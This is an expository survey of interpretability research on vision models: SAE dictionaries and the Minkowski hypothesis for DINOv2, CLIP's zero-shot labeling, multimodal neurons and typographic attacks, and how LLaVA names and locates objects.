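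Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that the stability in the earlier experiments came instead from starting every run with the same dictionary of cluster centres, which meant that their dictionaries were identical before training began. They trained pairs of SAEs on DINOv2 patches from photographs of rabbits, matched the items in each pair's two dictionaries and measured the average distance between matched items. A distance of 0 means that the matched items point in the same direction, and 1 means that they are perpendicular.

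| Pair of SAEs | Distance between dictionaries | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, different random starts | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| With the mixture rule, same start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, same start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The ordinary SAEs that shared a starting point agreed with each other most, so the mixture rule was not needed for stability and seems to have reduced it. In a further test, on a language model, SAEs that used the rule and started from different dictionaries converged at about half the rate of ordinary ones.

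The vision test covers only one class of images and one set of training settings. Fel and colleagues also describe their 32,000-item dictionary as starting from random values, so the objection about shared starts may not apply to it directly. But the objection does undermine the earlier results they cite as evidence that the dictionary is stable. Single concepts are therefore less reliable evidence than patterns across many concepts. An accident of training could produce one odd boundary detector, but it is unlikely to fill the entire top 50 for segmentation with them. The "Elsewhere" pattern also recurs across classes, though always within one dictionary. Training several more dictionaries from different starting points would test whether the pattern holds, and would take fairly little compute.

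### Directions or regions

An SAE presupposes a view of how networks store information, called the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, a hidden state *a* is a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary:

*a* = *zD*

The hypothesis adds that there are far more directions than dimensions, that any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and that only a few entries of *z* are nonzero. This extends the idea of superposition from InceptionV1 to networks in general. Because the directions are nearly perpendicular, activating one concept hardly changes the apparent strength of the others.

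DINOv2's 768 dimensions can fit 32,000 nearly perpendicular directions. Fel and colleagues computed an arrangement in which every pair is within about four degrees of perpendicular. In the dictionary that the SAE learned, most pairs of concepts are also close to perpendicular, but some concepts form tight clusters, and others, such as white and black shirts, point in almost exactly opposite directions. Three concepts are active across the whole dataset and encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom, which doesn't fit the idea that each concept is active only occasionally.

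Some of these departures may come from the method. The SAE is trained to reduce its total error, so it places more dictionary items where the activations vary most. The mixture rule also ties every item to real activations, so the items can't spread out freely.

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It describes a hidden state as a sum of mixtures:

hidden state = (mixture of points from group 1) + (mixture of points from group 2) + …

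Each group's points are archetypes, or typical examples, and only a few groups contribute to any one hidden state. One group might contain animals and another colours. Suppose "rabbit" is the point (4, 0), "fox" is (0, 4), "brown" is (1, 0) and "white" is (0, 1). A patch that is three quarters rabbit and one quarter fox gets (3, 1) from the animal group. If it is also half brown and half white, it gets (0.5, 0.5) from the colour group, and its hidden state is the sum, (3.5, 1.5). The possible mixtures within a group form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives a set called their Minkowski sum.

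If "rabbit" is a direction, researchers can push a hidden state towards it indefinitely, but if it is an archetype, they can only push until its share reaches 1. Pushing further produces states that the network never produces by itself. Fel and colleagues suggest this could explain why such interventions often stop working when they become too strong.

If the hypothesis is right, the format would also be mixed. Hidden states would vary by degrees within a region, as sensory features do, while the archetypes would mark out categories. The hypothesis draws on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's model of concepts as convex regions, in which anything between two members of a category is also a member.

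There is a mathematical argument for the hypothesis. An attention head outputs a weighted average, or mixture, of vectors, with softmax weights that are positive and add up to 1. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, so the result is a sum of mixtures. The proof is correct, but it holds for any transformer, including one with random weights, and the vectors being mixed come from the tokens of the current image. So it doesn't show that training has given DINOv2 lasting archetypes for rabbits or for brown.

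The measurements are at best suggestive evidence for the hypothesis. Straight lines between two tokens soon left the range of real hidden states, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. Fel and colleagues count this in favour of the hypothesis, but a sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line should stay inside it. The result fits only if different tokens use different groups, which the hypothesis allows, or if real tokens fill only part of the region. In another test, mixtures of about ten archetypes reconstructed an image's tokens at least as well as the SAE did, but the archetypes were specific to each image, whereas the SAE used one dictionary for all images. The archetypes also fell into groups that tended to be active together, but the researchers had first sorted them by clustering, which tends to make groups visible.

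Fel and colleagues call the results preliminary, limited to DINOv2-B and compatible with other explanations. They don't claim to have refuted the linear hypothesis. They also prove that the regions that make up a Minkowski sum can't be determined from the sum alone. For example, a rectangle four units wide could be the sum of a vertical segment and horizontal segments of lengths 1 and 3, or of the same vertical segment and two horizontal segments of length 2. Finding the real groups would require information from inside the network, such as the attention weights and each head's output.

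Later work has mostly examined related ideas. Goodfire found that SAEs break up curved surfaces of hidden states into many redundant features, and developed a method that learns blocks of directions together. On data with a known structure, this method recovered the surfaces much better than a standard SAE. The blocks resemble the groups in the Minkowski hypothesis, but finding them doesn't show that their contents combine as mixtures. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) also looks for directions, but in a description of how the network transforms each input instead of in the hidden states. It reports that features found this way correspond reliably between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3.

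A more direct test could use the method from *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which checks whether a mixture of a few archetypes can reproduce what each cluster of SAE features contributes to the hidden state. Applying this method to each DINOv2 attention head separately could show whether each head has its own archetypes and whether they stay the same across images.

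## How CLIP labels an image by comparing it with text

DINOv2 needs a head trained on labeled photographs before it can label an image. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021, gets its head from written descriptions. To sort photographs into cats, collies and teapots, a user writes a short description of each category, without supplying any example photographs, and CLIP picks the description that best matches each photograph. But CLIP also responds to words in a photograph, so it sometimes labels an object by the writing on it.

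### Training on images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP's image encoder, a CNN or a ViT, turns an image into a vector, and its text encoder, a transformer, turns a text into a vector with the same number of entries. Training pushes the encoders to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption.

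CLIP measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (length of *u* × length of *v*)

For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, and perpendicular ones have a cosine of 0.

At each training step, CLIP processes a batch of 32,768 images with their captions and computes the cosine for every possible pairing, more than a billion in all. For each image, softmax turns the cosines into probabilities over the captions in the batch:

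p(caption *j* for image *i*) = exp(*s* × cos(image *i*, caption *j*)) / sum of exp(*s* × cos(image *i*, caption *k*)) over all captions *k*

CLIP learns the scaling factor *s* during training, up to a maximum of 100. The loss for an image is −log of the probability CLIP gives its real caption, so the loss is about 0.05 if that probability is 95% and 3 if it is 5%. CLIP also calculates a loss for each caption by choosing among all the images, and averages the two losses. This method, called contrastive training, raises the cosines of real pairs and lowers those of mismatched ones.

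The mismatched captions in a batch affect what the encoders learn. If only one image shows a cat, detecting the cat is enough to find its caption. If several do, the encoders also have to represent details such as the breed or the sofa the cat is lying on.

Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict captions word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words a caption contained, regardless of order. Training the simpler model on the contrastive task instead made it learn another four times faster.

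### Labeling without examples

CLIP uses the same comparison to label a photograph. A program puts each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a cat." CLIP computes the cosine between the photograph's vector and each sentence's vector, multiplies the cosines by the scaling factor and applies softmax. Researchers call this zero-shot labeling because it needs no training examples for the labels.

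Suppose the cosines are 0.28 for "cat", 0.25 for "collie" and 0.20 for "teapot". Multiplying by 100 gives logits of 28, 25 and 20. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so we can subtract 28 from each to get 0, −3 and −8. The exponentials are 1, 0.0498 and 0.0003, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.03%. Without the scaling, all three probabilities would lie between 31% and 35%.

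The sentence vectors work the same way as the lists of class weights in DINOv2's classifier head, so Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. Their best model labeled 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labeled ImageNet photographs.

The wording of the sentences affects CLIP's accuracy. The label "boxer" alone could mean a dog or an athlete, and ImageNet has separate classes for crane the bird and crane the machine. Using "A photo of a {label}" instead of just the label raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the vectors of 80 different wordings added another 3.5.

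CLIP did much worse on images unlike those in its training data. It recognised only 88% of handwritten digits, fewer than a simple classifier working on the raw pixels, and its accuracy was close to chance at estimating the distance to the nearest car.

### How the alternatives change the label

The 95% for "cat" is relative to the other labels, "collie" and "teapot". If the user deletes "cat" from the list, the probability of "collie" rises from 5% to over 99%. If the user instead adds "kitten" and its cosine is 0.285, "kitten" gets 61% and "cat" falls to 37%. The photograph's vector is the same each time, because the image encoder never receives the list of labels. CLIP therefore separates representing an image from assigning it a category more cleanly than most networks do, although the image vector may already be organised largely by category.

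The label CLIP chooses depends on which labels it is offered. Radford and colleagues found an example of this when they had CLIP label photographs of faces. The labels were combinations of race and gender, plus three terms related to crime, such as "thief", and four non-human terms, such as "animal". CLIP gave one of these seven harmful labels to 35.0% of the photographs of children aged 3 to 9. When the researchers added the label "child", the share fell to 4.3%. CLIP picks the closest match on the list even if it is a poor one, and the original list had no good description of a child's age.

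A longer list of possible labels can also make the task harder. CLIP identified 59.2% of celebrity photographs when it chose among 100 names, but 43.3% when it chose among 1,000. On 515 images from surveillance cameras, it picked the right caption 91.8% of the time from a list of at least six. Radford and colleagues then added nearly correct captions, such as "parking lot with red car" for a parking lot with a white car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly correct caption 40.7% of the time. A linear probe on the image vectors could help show whether the vectors lacked the detail needed to tell the two captions apart or the comparison with text failed to use it.

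### Multimodal neurons

In 2005, neuroscientists described human neurons that respond to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient sees a photograph, a drawing or the written name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported similar units in CLIP's image encoder and called them multimodal neurons. They mostly studied a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is a modified ResNet.

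One unit near the end of CLIP's image encoder responds to photographs of spiders, photographs and comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and images of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Goh and colleagues compared these units with one in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

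Goh and colleagues relied heavily on feature visualization, which later work showed can mislead, but they had other evidence. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they sorted about 650 images by hand. More than 90% of the images that raised its activation above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to people close to him, such as Mike Pence.

Researchers also tested some units causally. For each of several emotion words, they found the image unit that contributed most to the match with the word and raised its activation while the encoder processed a blank image. This increased the word's logit. These units can therefore affect a label, though a blank image with one artificially activated unit is far from anything the encoder normally processes.

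In a sample of 50 units from the layer they studied, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. Not every subject has its own unit. According to *multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's post announcing the findings, CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco unit. They suspected that the encoder represents the city as a direction across many units or in some more complex form.

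### An apple labeled "iPod"

If a written word and the thing it names activate the same units, writing a word on an object might change the object's label. OpenAI's researchers stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP labeled the apple an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP assigned higher confidence to this label than to its label for the apple without the paper. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack.

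They also added words to photographs digitally, repeating each word eight times at fixed positions. When the word was "iPod" and the photograph showed a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Adding "pizza" to a photograph of a chihuahua lowered the probability of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%.

To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues applied each of several words to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attempt as a success if it changed the most probable label to the target label.

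| Text added to the photograph | Target label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only about 7% to 8% of the pixels. However, the researchers had searched for words that worked well, so the success rates for arbitrary words would probably be lower. These rates come from linear heads trained on CLIP's image features, without the text encoder. The written word therefore already has a strong effect on the image features, and the problem can't lie only in the comparison with sentences.

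### Concepts or associations

One interpretation is that a unit such as the one for Spider-Man represents a concept independently of its visual form. The written word "spider" looks nothing like a spider, so the encoder must connect them by something other than appearance. It also does more than match written words with label names, since "meow" and "$$$" are not ImageNet class names.

Another interpretation is that the encoder has learned to associate written words with the things they name. Pictures of iPods and pictures that contain the word "iPod" probably come with similar captions, so contrastive training rewards the encoder for giving them similar vectors. Goh and colleagues lean towards an interpretation like this. They compare the units to topics, which also group things that people tend to mention together, and warn that the name "concept neurons" might encourage overinterpretation.

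The responses of several units support the association reading. One unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their spelling. Another responds to angels, the words "Los Angeles" and California on a map. Goh and colleagues haven't ruled out coincidence, but associations formed through written words would explain these combinations. The yellow unit also responds to the word "banana", which needn't be printed in yellow, and this suggests something looser than a concept of yellow.

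Association explains both the broad responses and the errors, so I would not need a separate concept to account for the apple.

People also associate words with things, but someone who reads "iPod" on an apple can still tell it is an apple. The closest human parallel is the Stroop effect, in which people name the colour of a word's ink more slowly, and with more mistakes, when the word names a different colour. CLIP made many errors when Goh and colleagues had it label the ink colour in such images. It performs a fixed amount of computation on every image, so it can't compensate by taking longer.

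The image vector can still contain information about the apple when CLIP makes this kind of error. Soon after the announcement, users reported informally that better descriptions greatly reduced the errors. If "an apple with a piece of paper saying iPod" scores higher than "an iPod", the vector must contain information about the fruit that couldn't be seen from the results with the short list of labels.

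On either interpretation, these units, like the items in DINOv2's dictionary, are not concepts in Block's sense. The units could become concepts when the image encoder becomes part of a VLM.

### Splitting the image vector by attention head

In the versions of CLIP that use a ViT, researchers can trace the image vector back to individual attention heads. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that every attention layer and MLP adds its output to the class token's hidden state. The final state is therefore a sum, which Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, write as

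*z*<sub>final</sub> = *z*<sub>initial</sub> + Σ<sub>l</sub> *m*<sub>l</sub> + Σ<sub>l</sub> Σ<sub>h</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> *c*<sub>l,h,t</sub>

Here *m*<sub>l</sub> is the output of the MLP in layer *l*, and *c*<sub>l,h,t</sub> is what head *h* in layer *l* adds from token *t*. Adding up the terms for one head or one patch gives its contribution. The last few attention layers have a large direct effect on the result.

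Each contribution is a vector in the space that images and texts share, so researchers can compare it with text descriptions. Suppose one head contributes 0.05 of the 0.28 cosine between the photograph and "cat", and nothing to the cosines for the other two labels. Removing this head lowers the cosine for "cat" to 0.23 and leaves "collie" at 0.25, if we ignore the small change in the image vector's length. The probability of "cat" then falls from 95% to about 12%.

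Gandelsman and colleagues described what each head does by searching for a set of texts that accounts for most of the variation in its output across images. A head may be a colour head if its output moves towards "red" or "blue" as the colours in the images change, but hardly changes with the objects. They labelled all 64 heads in the late layers and found that some had specific roles, including colour, shape, location and counting. In these heads, the encoder keeps some visual features partly separate until the final sum. However, the texts describe only a head's output, and a head that responds to several properties can look more specialised than it is if the texts capture just one.

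The researchers also used the heads' roles to choose which heads to ablate. They used Waterbirds, a set of images that tests whether a classifier identifies birds by their backgrounds, for example by calling a land bird a waterbird because it appears in front of a lake. Ablating heads that carry information about location made the model rely less on the background. This is causal evidence that the heads' contributions affect the label, and it supports the descriptions of their roles. The evidence covers only what each head adds directly to the image vector, but a head in an earlier layer can also influence the label through later layers.

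The same approach could test why CLIP labels the apple "iPod". If the written word affects the image vector mainly through a few heads that respond to writing, removing those heads' contributions should change the label back to "apple", as long as other heads still contribute information about the fruit. If the label doesn't change back, the result would be harder to interpret, because earlier layers might already have spread the word's effect across many heads.

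Heads are less informative in the ResNet versions of CLIP, where Goh and colleagues found most of the neurons they described. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out that these models have few heads compared with the number of concepts they represent, so each head encodes several. The paper therefore splits each head's contribution by the neuron it comes from. The contribution of each neuron-head pair still lies in the shared space, so it can be compared with text.

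### Different routes for pictures and written words

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traced how a CLIP ViT and DINOv2 get from colours and lines to an abstract label such as "angry". Neurons and heads near the output don't reveal this process. The study used icons, which often show an abstract idea through something concrete, such as anger through fire and an upset face. Some icons also contained the written label, and some contained little else.

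Their main tool was the transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP and imitates the MLP's output instead of reconstructing a hidden state. The features it learns can therefore stand in for the computation itself. Ding and colleagues measured the influence of one feature on a later one as

influence = (activation of the earlier feature) × (change in the later feature per unit of the earlier one)

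If a "fire" feature has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation raises the logit for "angry" by 0.5, the feature's influence on that logit is 1. The researchers started from the logit and divided the credit among the features that raised it, in proportion to their influence. If there were two such features, with influences of 3 and 1, they would get 75% and 25% of the credit. The researchers then repeated this division layer by layer.

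In CLIP, features for colours and simple shapes had the largest share in every layer, but the shares for objects, abstract ideas and text grew gradually with depth. This progression resembles the one in InceptionV1, with no sharp boundary between sensory features and categories. For icons that consisted mainly of the written label, many paths ran from visual features to features for text and formed a clearly separate group.

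This result may come partly from how Ding and colleagues named the features. They named each one after things present in the icon, so an icon that is mostly text will tend to yield names related to text. But the shift towards text was much weaker in DINOv2, which learned without captions. This suggests that training with captions helped CLIP develop a way to read text, although the two models also differ in other ways.

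Ding and colleagues also checked whether the concrete features that mattered most for a label were the ones named most often alongside it in training captions. The average correlations were only about 0.07, which is evidence against a simple version of the association explanation, in which the encoder connects fire with anger because captions mention them together. The result is weaker evidence about the apple, because the relevant association there is between words inside an image and words in its caption, which the researchers didn't measure.

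To test whether the paths affect the label, they added random noise to the features on the most important paths. Strong noise on paths that carried half of the credit reduced the probability of the correct label to about a seventh of its original value, while the same noise on randomly chosen features had a far smaller effect. The published figures combine icons with and without writing, so they show that the paths matter overall but don't measure the effect of the path for written words separately.

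## How LLaVA names an object in a picture

CLIP can only choose among descriptions that a user supplies. LLaVA, a family of open vision-language models first released in 2023, can write "dog" without a list of options because it joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Version 1.5 has a simple design and anyone can download it, so many studies of how a vision-language model names an object start with it.

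### From patches to image tokens

Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a dog on a rug and asks, "What animal is this?" The model resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. CLIP's vision transformer cuts it into 24 rows of 24 patches and returns a vector for each of the 576 patches. The connector then converts each vector separately into an image token. If the dog covers 50 patches, 50 of the 576 image tokens are object tokens, and each still corresponds to a known place in the photograph.

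The language model processes the image tokens followed by the question tokens. As in CLIP's encoder, each layer adds the outputs of attention and an MLP to each token's hidden state, but here a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Information can therefore pass from the dog's tokens to the question's tokens, but not back. The last token can receive information from both the image and the question, and the model computes the first word of its answer from that token's hidden state.

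In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) report that the connector's outputs make no sense as words. For example, the connector doesn't turn a dog patch into the language model's own input vector for the word "dog". LLaVA also isn't trained to produce a word at an image token, since its training only rewards the right text after the image.

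### Reading an image token layer by layer

The logit lens shows how the image tokens change from there. Its formula is

logits<sub>i,l</sub> = *W*<sub>U</sub> *h*<sub>i,l</sub>

where *h*<sub>i,l</sub> is the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l*, and *W*<sub>U</sub> is the model's output matrix, which has one row of weights for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary.

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and the output matrix has the rows (2, 0) for "fur" and (1, 2) for "dog". If a patch on the dog's back has the state (1, 0) at layer 10, the logit is 2 for "fur" and 1 for "dog". If later layers change the state to (1, 2), the top word becomes "dog", with a logit of 5, even though the logit for "fur" is still 2.

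Veikherman and colleagues give an example from LLaVA. For tokens on a plate, the logit lens returns nothing informative in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. So the category and two of the plate's visible properties become readable at similar depths, whereas InceptionV1 detects curves several layers before it detects dogs. The comparison is not quite fair, because the logit lens can only return words. CLIP's encoder may have represented the plate's whiteness much earlier in a form that the lens can't translate.

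Neo and colleagues also found tokens that produced words for details. Tokens on a patterned sweater produced "cross" and "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and tokens on a child's face produced "look" and "gaz". In 170 photographs with large objects, they counted the object tokens whose top word was the object's name. The average was 23.7% in the best layer for each photograph, which was on average layer 25.7 out of 33. In another VLM, Qwen2-VL-2B, the average was 6.5%. These rates are high for a choice among tens of thousands of words, but most of the dog's tokens would still not have "dog" as their top word. Some of the rest probably produce a word for a part or a pattern.

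A few readable words had no effect on the answer. In a photograph of several apples, background tokens produced numbers that may have referred to the count. When Neo and colleagues removed those tokens, the model's description stayed the same and the numbers were still readable. They suspect the numbers are a by-product of the language model's processing.

The lens also misses a lot. In the late layers that *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) examined, image tokens mostly produced commas, "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component that the image tokens' hidden states share with ordinary text, the same tokens produced "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". Another problem, according to *LatentLens* (2026), is that the output matrix is made for predicting the next word. For one token correctly described as "couch", the logit lens gave "potato", presumably because of the phrase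 "couch potato". *LatentLens* instead compares an image token with the hidden states of pieces of text and lists the closest. For a patch of a church tower, it returned accurate descriptions such as "large tower with clocks" at every layer.

### Where image vectors match the language model's features

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of the output matrix. They connected CLIP to a small language model, Gemma-2-2b-it, and trained only the linear connector between them. Because the language model's weights stayed frozen, they could use SAEs that others had already trained on its processing of text. If these SAEs can reconstruct the hidden state of an image token showing a dog from a few of their features, the language model represents the dog with features it also uses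 for text.

At every layer, they measured the reconstruction error, the number of active SAE items, and whether the strongest items fitted the picture. To judge the fit, they discarded items that are active on a large share of images or texts, took the three strongest remaining items, and had GPT-4o judge whether any of those items' descriptions clearly matched something in the image. All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. Before that, the image tokens did not fit the language model's features well, even though the connector had placed them among the model's input tokens.

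*LatentLens*, by contrast, found readable image tokens at all layers, but its test was less strict. A dog token can be closer to a text about dogs than to any other text, yet too far from all of the texts for an SAE to reconstruct it. The delay may also be longer in Venhoff and colleagues' model than in LLaVA-1.5, whose language model did adapt to images during training. Their model was also less accurate, scoring 72.6% on a test of whether an object is present, against 87% for LLaVA-1.5.

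A model can share features between pictures and text without every feature serving both equally. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined 5,000 SAE items from a later model, LLaVA-NeXT. They classed 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. An item counted as multimodal if the images and the texts that activated it most led to similar descriptions. The multimodal count rises to 223 with a looser similarity threshold and falls to 23 with a stricter one.

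### Removing the dog's tokens

A token that produces "dog" under a lens may still be irrelevant to the answer, so Neo and colleagues tested the effect of replacing tokens with the average image token from 50,000 photographs. This keeps each token's size typical but erases what was specific to the picture. They used only photographs in which LLaVA named a small object but stopped naming it when they covered it with noise. This excluded cases where the model could guess the object from its surroundings.

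The model had three tasks: describe the image, say whether the object was there, and answer questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5 | Description | Yes or no | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tokens (13 on average) | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object tokens and their neighbours (33) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
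| The 40 tokens with most influence by gradient | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| 40 random tokens | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

Neo and colleagues summarise this as a drop of over 70% when object tokens are removed, but that figure requires removing the ring of neighbouring tokens too. The object's own tokens account for at most a third of the answers. CLIP's encoder passes information between patches before the connector receives them, so the tokens around a dog can contain information about the dog. But this information doesn't seem to spread over the whole image in a form that LLaVA can use, or the hundreds of remaining tokens would have been enough to name the object.

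The set contains 4,318 photographs, but the LLaVA-1.5 percentages for object tokens in the first two tests are all multiples of 1/39, so they may come from only about 40 photographs. A larger experiment supports the main result. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) used 2,248 objects and had LLaVA-1.5 list everything in the picture. The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, named 58.1% of the objects normally, 19.4% without the object tokens, and 56.6% when the researchers instead removed the same number of random tokens.

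### Naming the dog and drawing a box around it

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also had the models give the coordinates of a box around an object. They scored a box by its overlap with the correct one:

overlap = (area that both boxes cover) / (area that at least one box covers)

If both boxes are 10 by 10 and one is 2 units too far to the right, they share an area of 80 and together cover 120, so the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. The researchers averaged the success rates at overlap thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and this box would pass only the 0.5 threshold.

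To test how the model locates a dog's edges, researchers copied randomly chosen dog tokens into the ring of tokens around the dog, so an eye might appear below the mouth. The predicted box grew by about one ring, and by two when they filled two rings. They call this containerization because the tokens mark out a container regardless of their order inside it.

They then shuffled the image tokens, either within the object or across the whole picture, in LLaVA-1.5 and in InternVL-3.5, a more recent VLM.

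| | Tokens in order | Object's tokens shuffled | All image tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, box | 35.3% | 35.3% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, name | 58.1% | 58.4% | 62.4% |
| InternVL-3.5 8B, box | 72.6% | 37.7% | 4.7% |
| InternVL-3.5 8B, name | 83.3% | 83.2% | 81.2% |

For LLaVA, the set of object tokens determines the box, and rearranging those tokens inside it makes no difference. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude the same for all their models, but InternVL lost almost half of its accuracy when the tokens were shuffled, so containerization is at best part of the explanation for that model. InternVL's boxes are much more precise to begin with and may depend on cues that the shuffling destroyed.

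Naming hardly depended on token order in either model. The researchers shuffled the tokens after the vision encoder had processed the intact photograph, so a token from a dog's ear may already have contained information about the whole dog. The result therefore doesn't show that a VLM recognises a dog as a jumble of parts. Burgert and colleagues, by contrast, shuffled the photograph itself, which kept their networks from combining the parts correctly.

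To place a box around an object, the model needs to know where each patch is in the image, but the vision encoder's output contains little of that information. Linear probes could read a patch's row and column from the early layers of both vision encoders, but hardly at all from the final ones. The probes could read position again inside the language model, most clearly around layer 12 in the smaller LLaVA and layer 7 in InternVL. The connector's output retained a strong signal only for the four corners of the image. Schaumlöffel and colleagues think that the language model infers the other positions from the order of the tokens, using the corners to determine where each row ends.

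### Heads for naming and heads for locating

The same study looked for the attention heads that matter for naming an object and for locating it. The researchers used an image-editing model to remove an object from each of 50 photographs. They ran the VLM on both versions, copied one head's output from the run with the object into the run without it, and measured how much of the difference between the model's predictions this removed. A few heads had large effects, and nearly all the others had almost none. The ten most important heads for naming and the ten most important for locating had only two heads in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL.

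*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) repeated this kind of analysis for questions about the relative position of two objects. Those questions also relied mostly on different heads from the ones used to locate a single object, though two or three of the top ten were the same.

Naming and locating are linked even though they use separate heads. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues switched off the heads that mattered for naming, the boxes also became much less accurate. They infer that the model first identifies the dog and then determines its extent. That is plausible, but they measured only the accuracy of the boxes in this experiment. Switching off the heads for locating and then having the model name the dog would show whether naming also depends on locating.

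### Attention knockout

The dog's tokens have to influence the last position, since the model computes its answer there. Attention knockout tests possible paths by blocking attention between chosen tokens at chosen layers. The researcher sets the raw attention score to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

Suppose the last token has attention scores of 2 for a dog token, 1 for a rug token and 0 for a word in the question. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With the dog token blocked, the weights are 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The method therefore removes what the last token receives from the dog token and also increases what it receives from the other tokens.

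Neo and colleagues blocked the path from the object tokens and their neighbours to the last position, using questions like the one about the bed. Blocking it in the first ten layers made no difference, but blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of the original. They concluded that the last position receives information directly from the object tokens in the middle to late layers. They also tested an earlier proposal that the model first summarises the picture in the last row of image tokens, and found no sign of this. Blocking all attention from the other image tokens to that row did not reduce performance.

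The model retained 67% of its performance even with the path from the dog to the last position blocked in every layer, so most of the information must have been able to arrive another way. The most likely route is through the question's tokens, because Neo and colleagues left their access to the image intact. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked that access as well, and in LLaVA this did the most damage in the early to middle layers, before the range that Neo and colleagues identified. That would make sense if the question's tokens collect information about the dog before the last position does, though the two studies used different tasks.

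### Two routes to the answer

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested both routes by patching instead of blocking. On the direct route, the last token takes information from the image tokens. On the other, the question's tokens take it from the image, and the last token takes it from them. The researchers paired two images with the same question and different answers, such as a circle and a square. They copied the hidden states of either the image tokens or the question's tokens from the square's run into the circle's run, and calculated

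restoration = (*P*<sub>patched</sub> − *P*<sub>circle</sub>) / (*P*<sub>square</sub> − *P*<sub>circle</sub>)

The three *P* values are the probabilities of the answer "square" in the patched run, the normal run on the circle and the normal run on the square. If these are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.95, the restoration is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5, so copying the states has moved the probability of "square" halfway from its value for the circle to its value for the square.

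In Qwen3-VL-4B, the main model in the study, the route from image to answer depended on the task. The researchers copied the question's tokens in every layer, so that these tokens contained information about a square while the image tokens still showed a circle. When the model named an object, its answer followed the image tokens in 100% of cases with drawn shapes and 96.7% with photographs. For questions about the relative position of two objects, it followed the question's tokens in 98% and 91.4% of cases. For questions about an object's place in the image, information went directly from the image tokens to the answer with drawn shapes, but mostly through the question's tokens with photographs.

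Listing the permitted answers in the prompt (for example, "dog, cat or horse") also shifted naming towards the route through the question. Ordinary paraphrases of the prompt did not change the route.

Salazar and colleagues then blocked the direct route, which naming seemed to use, and accuracy hardly changed. They also replaced the image with random noise and supplied only the question's hidden states from the original run. The model still named all the drawn shapes and 81.9% of the objects in photographs. The question's tokens therefore contain enough information to name the object, even when the model normally relies on the image tokens. The researchers warn that an ablation can show what a model can do rather than what it normally does. Someone who saw only the result of blocking the direct route would conclude that the route was unimportant.

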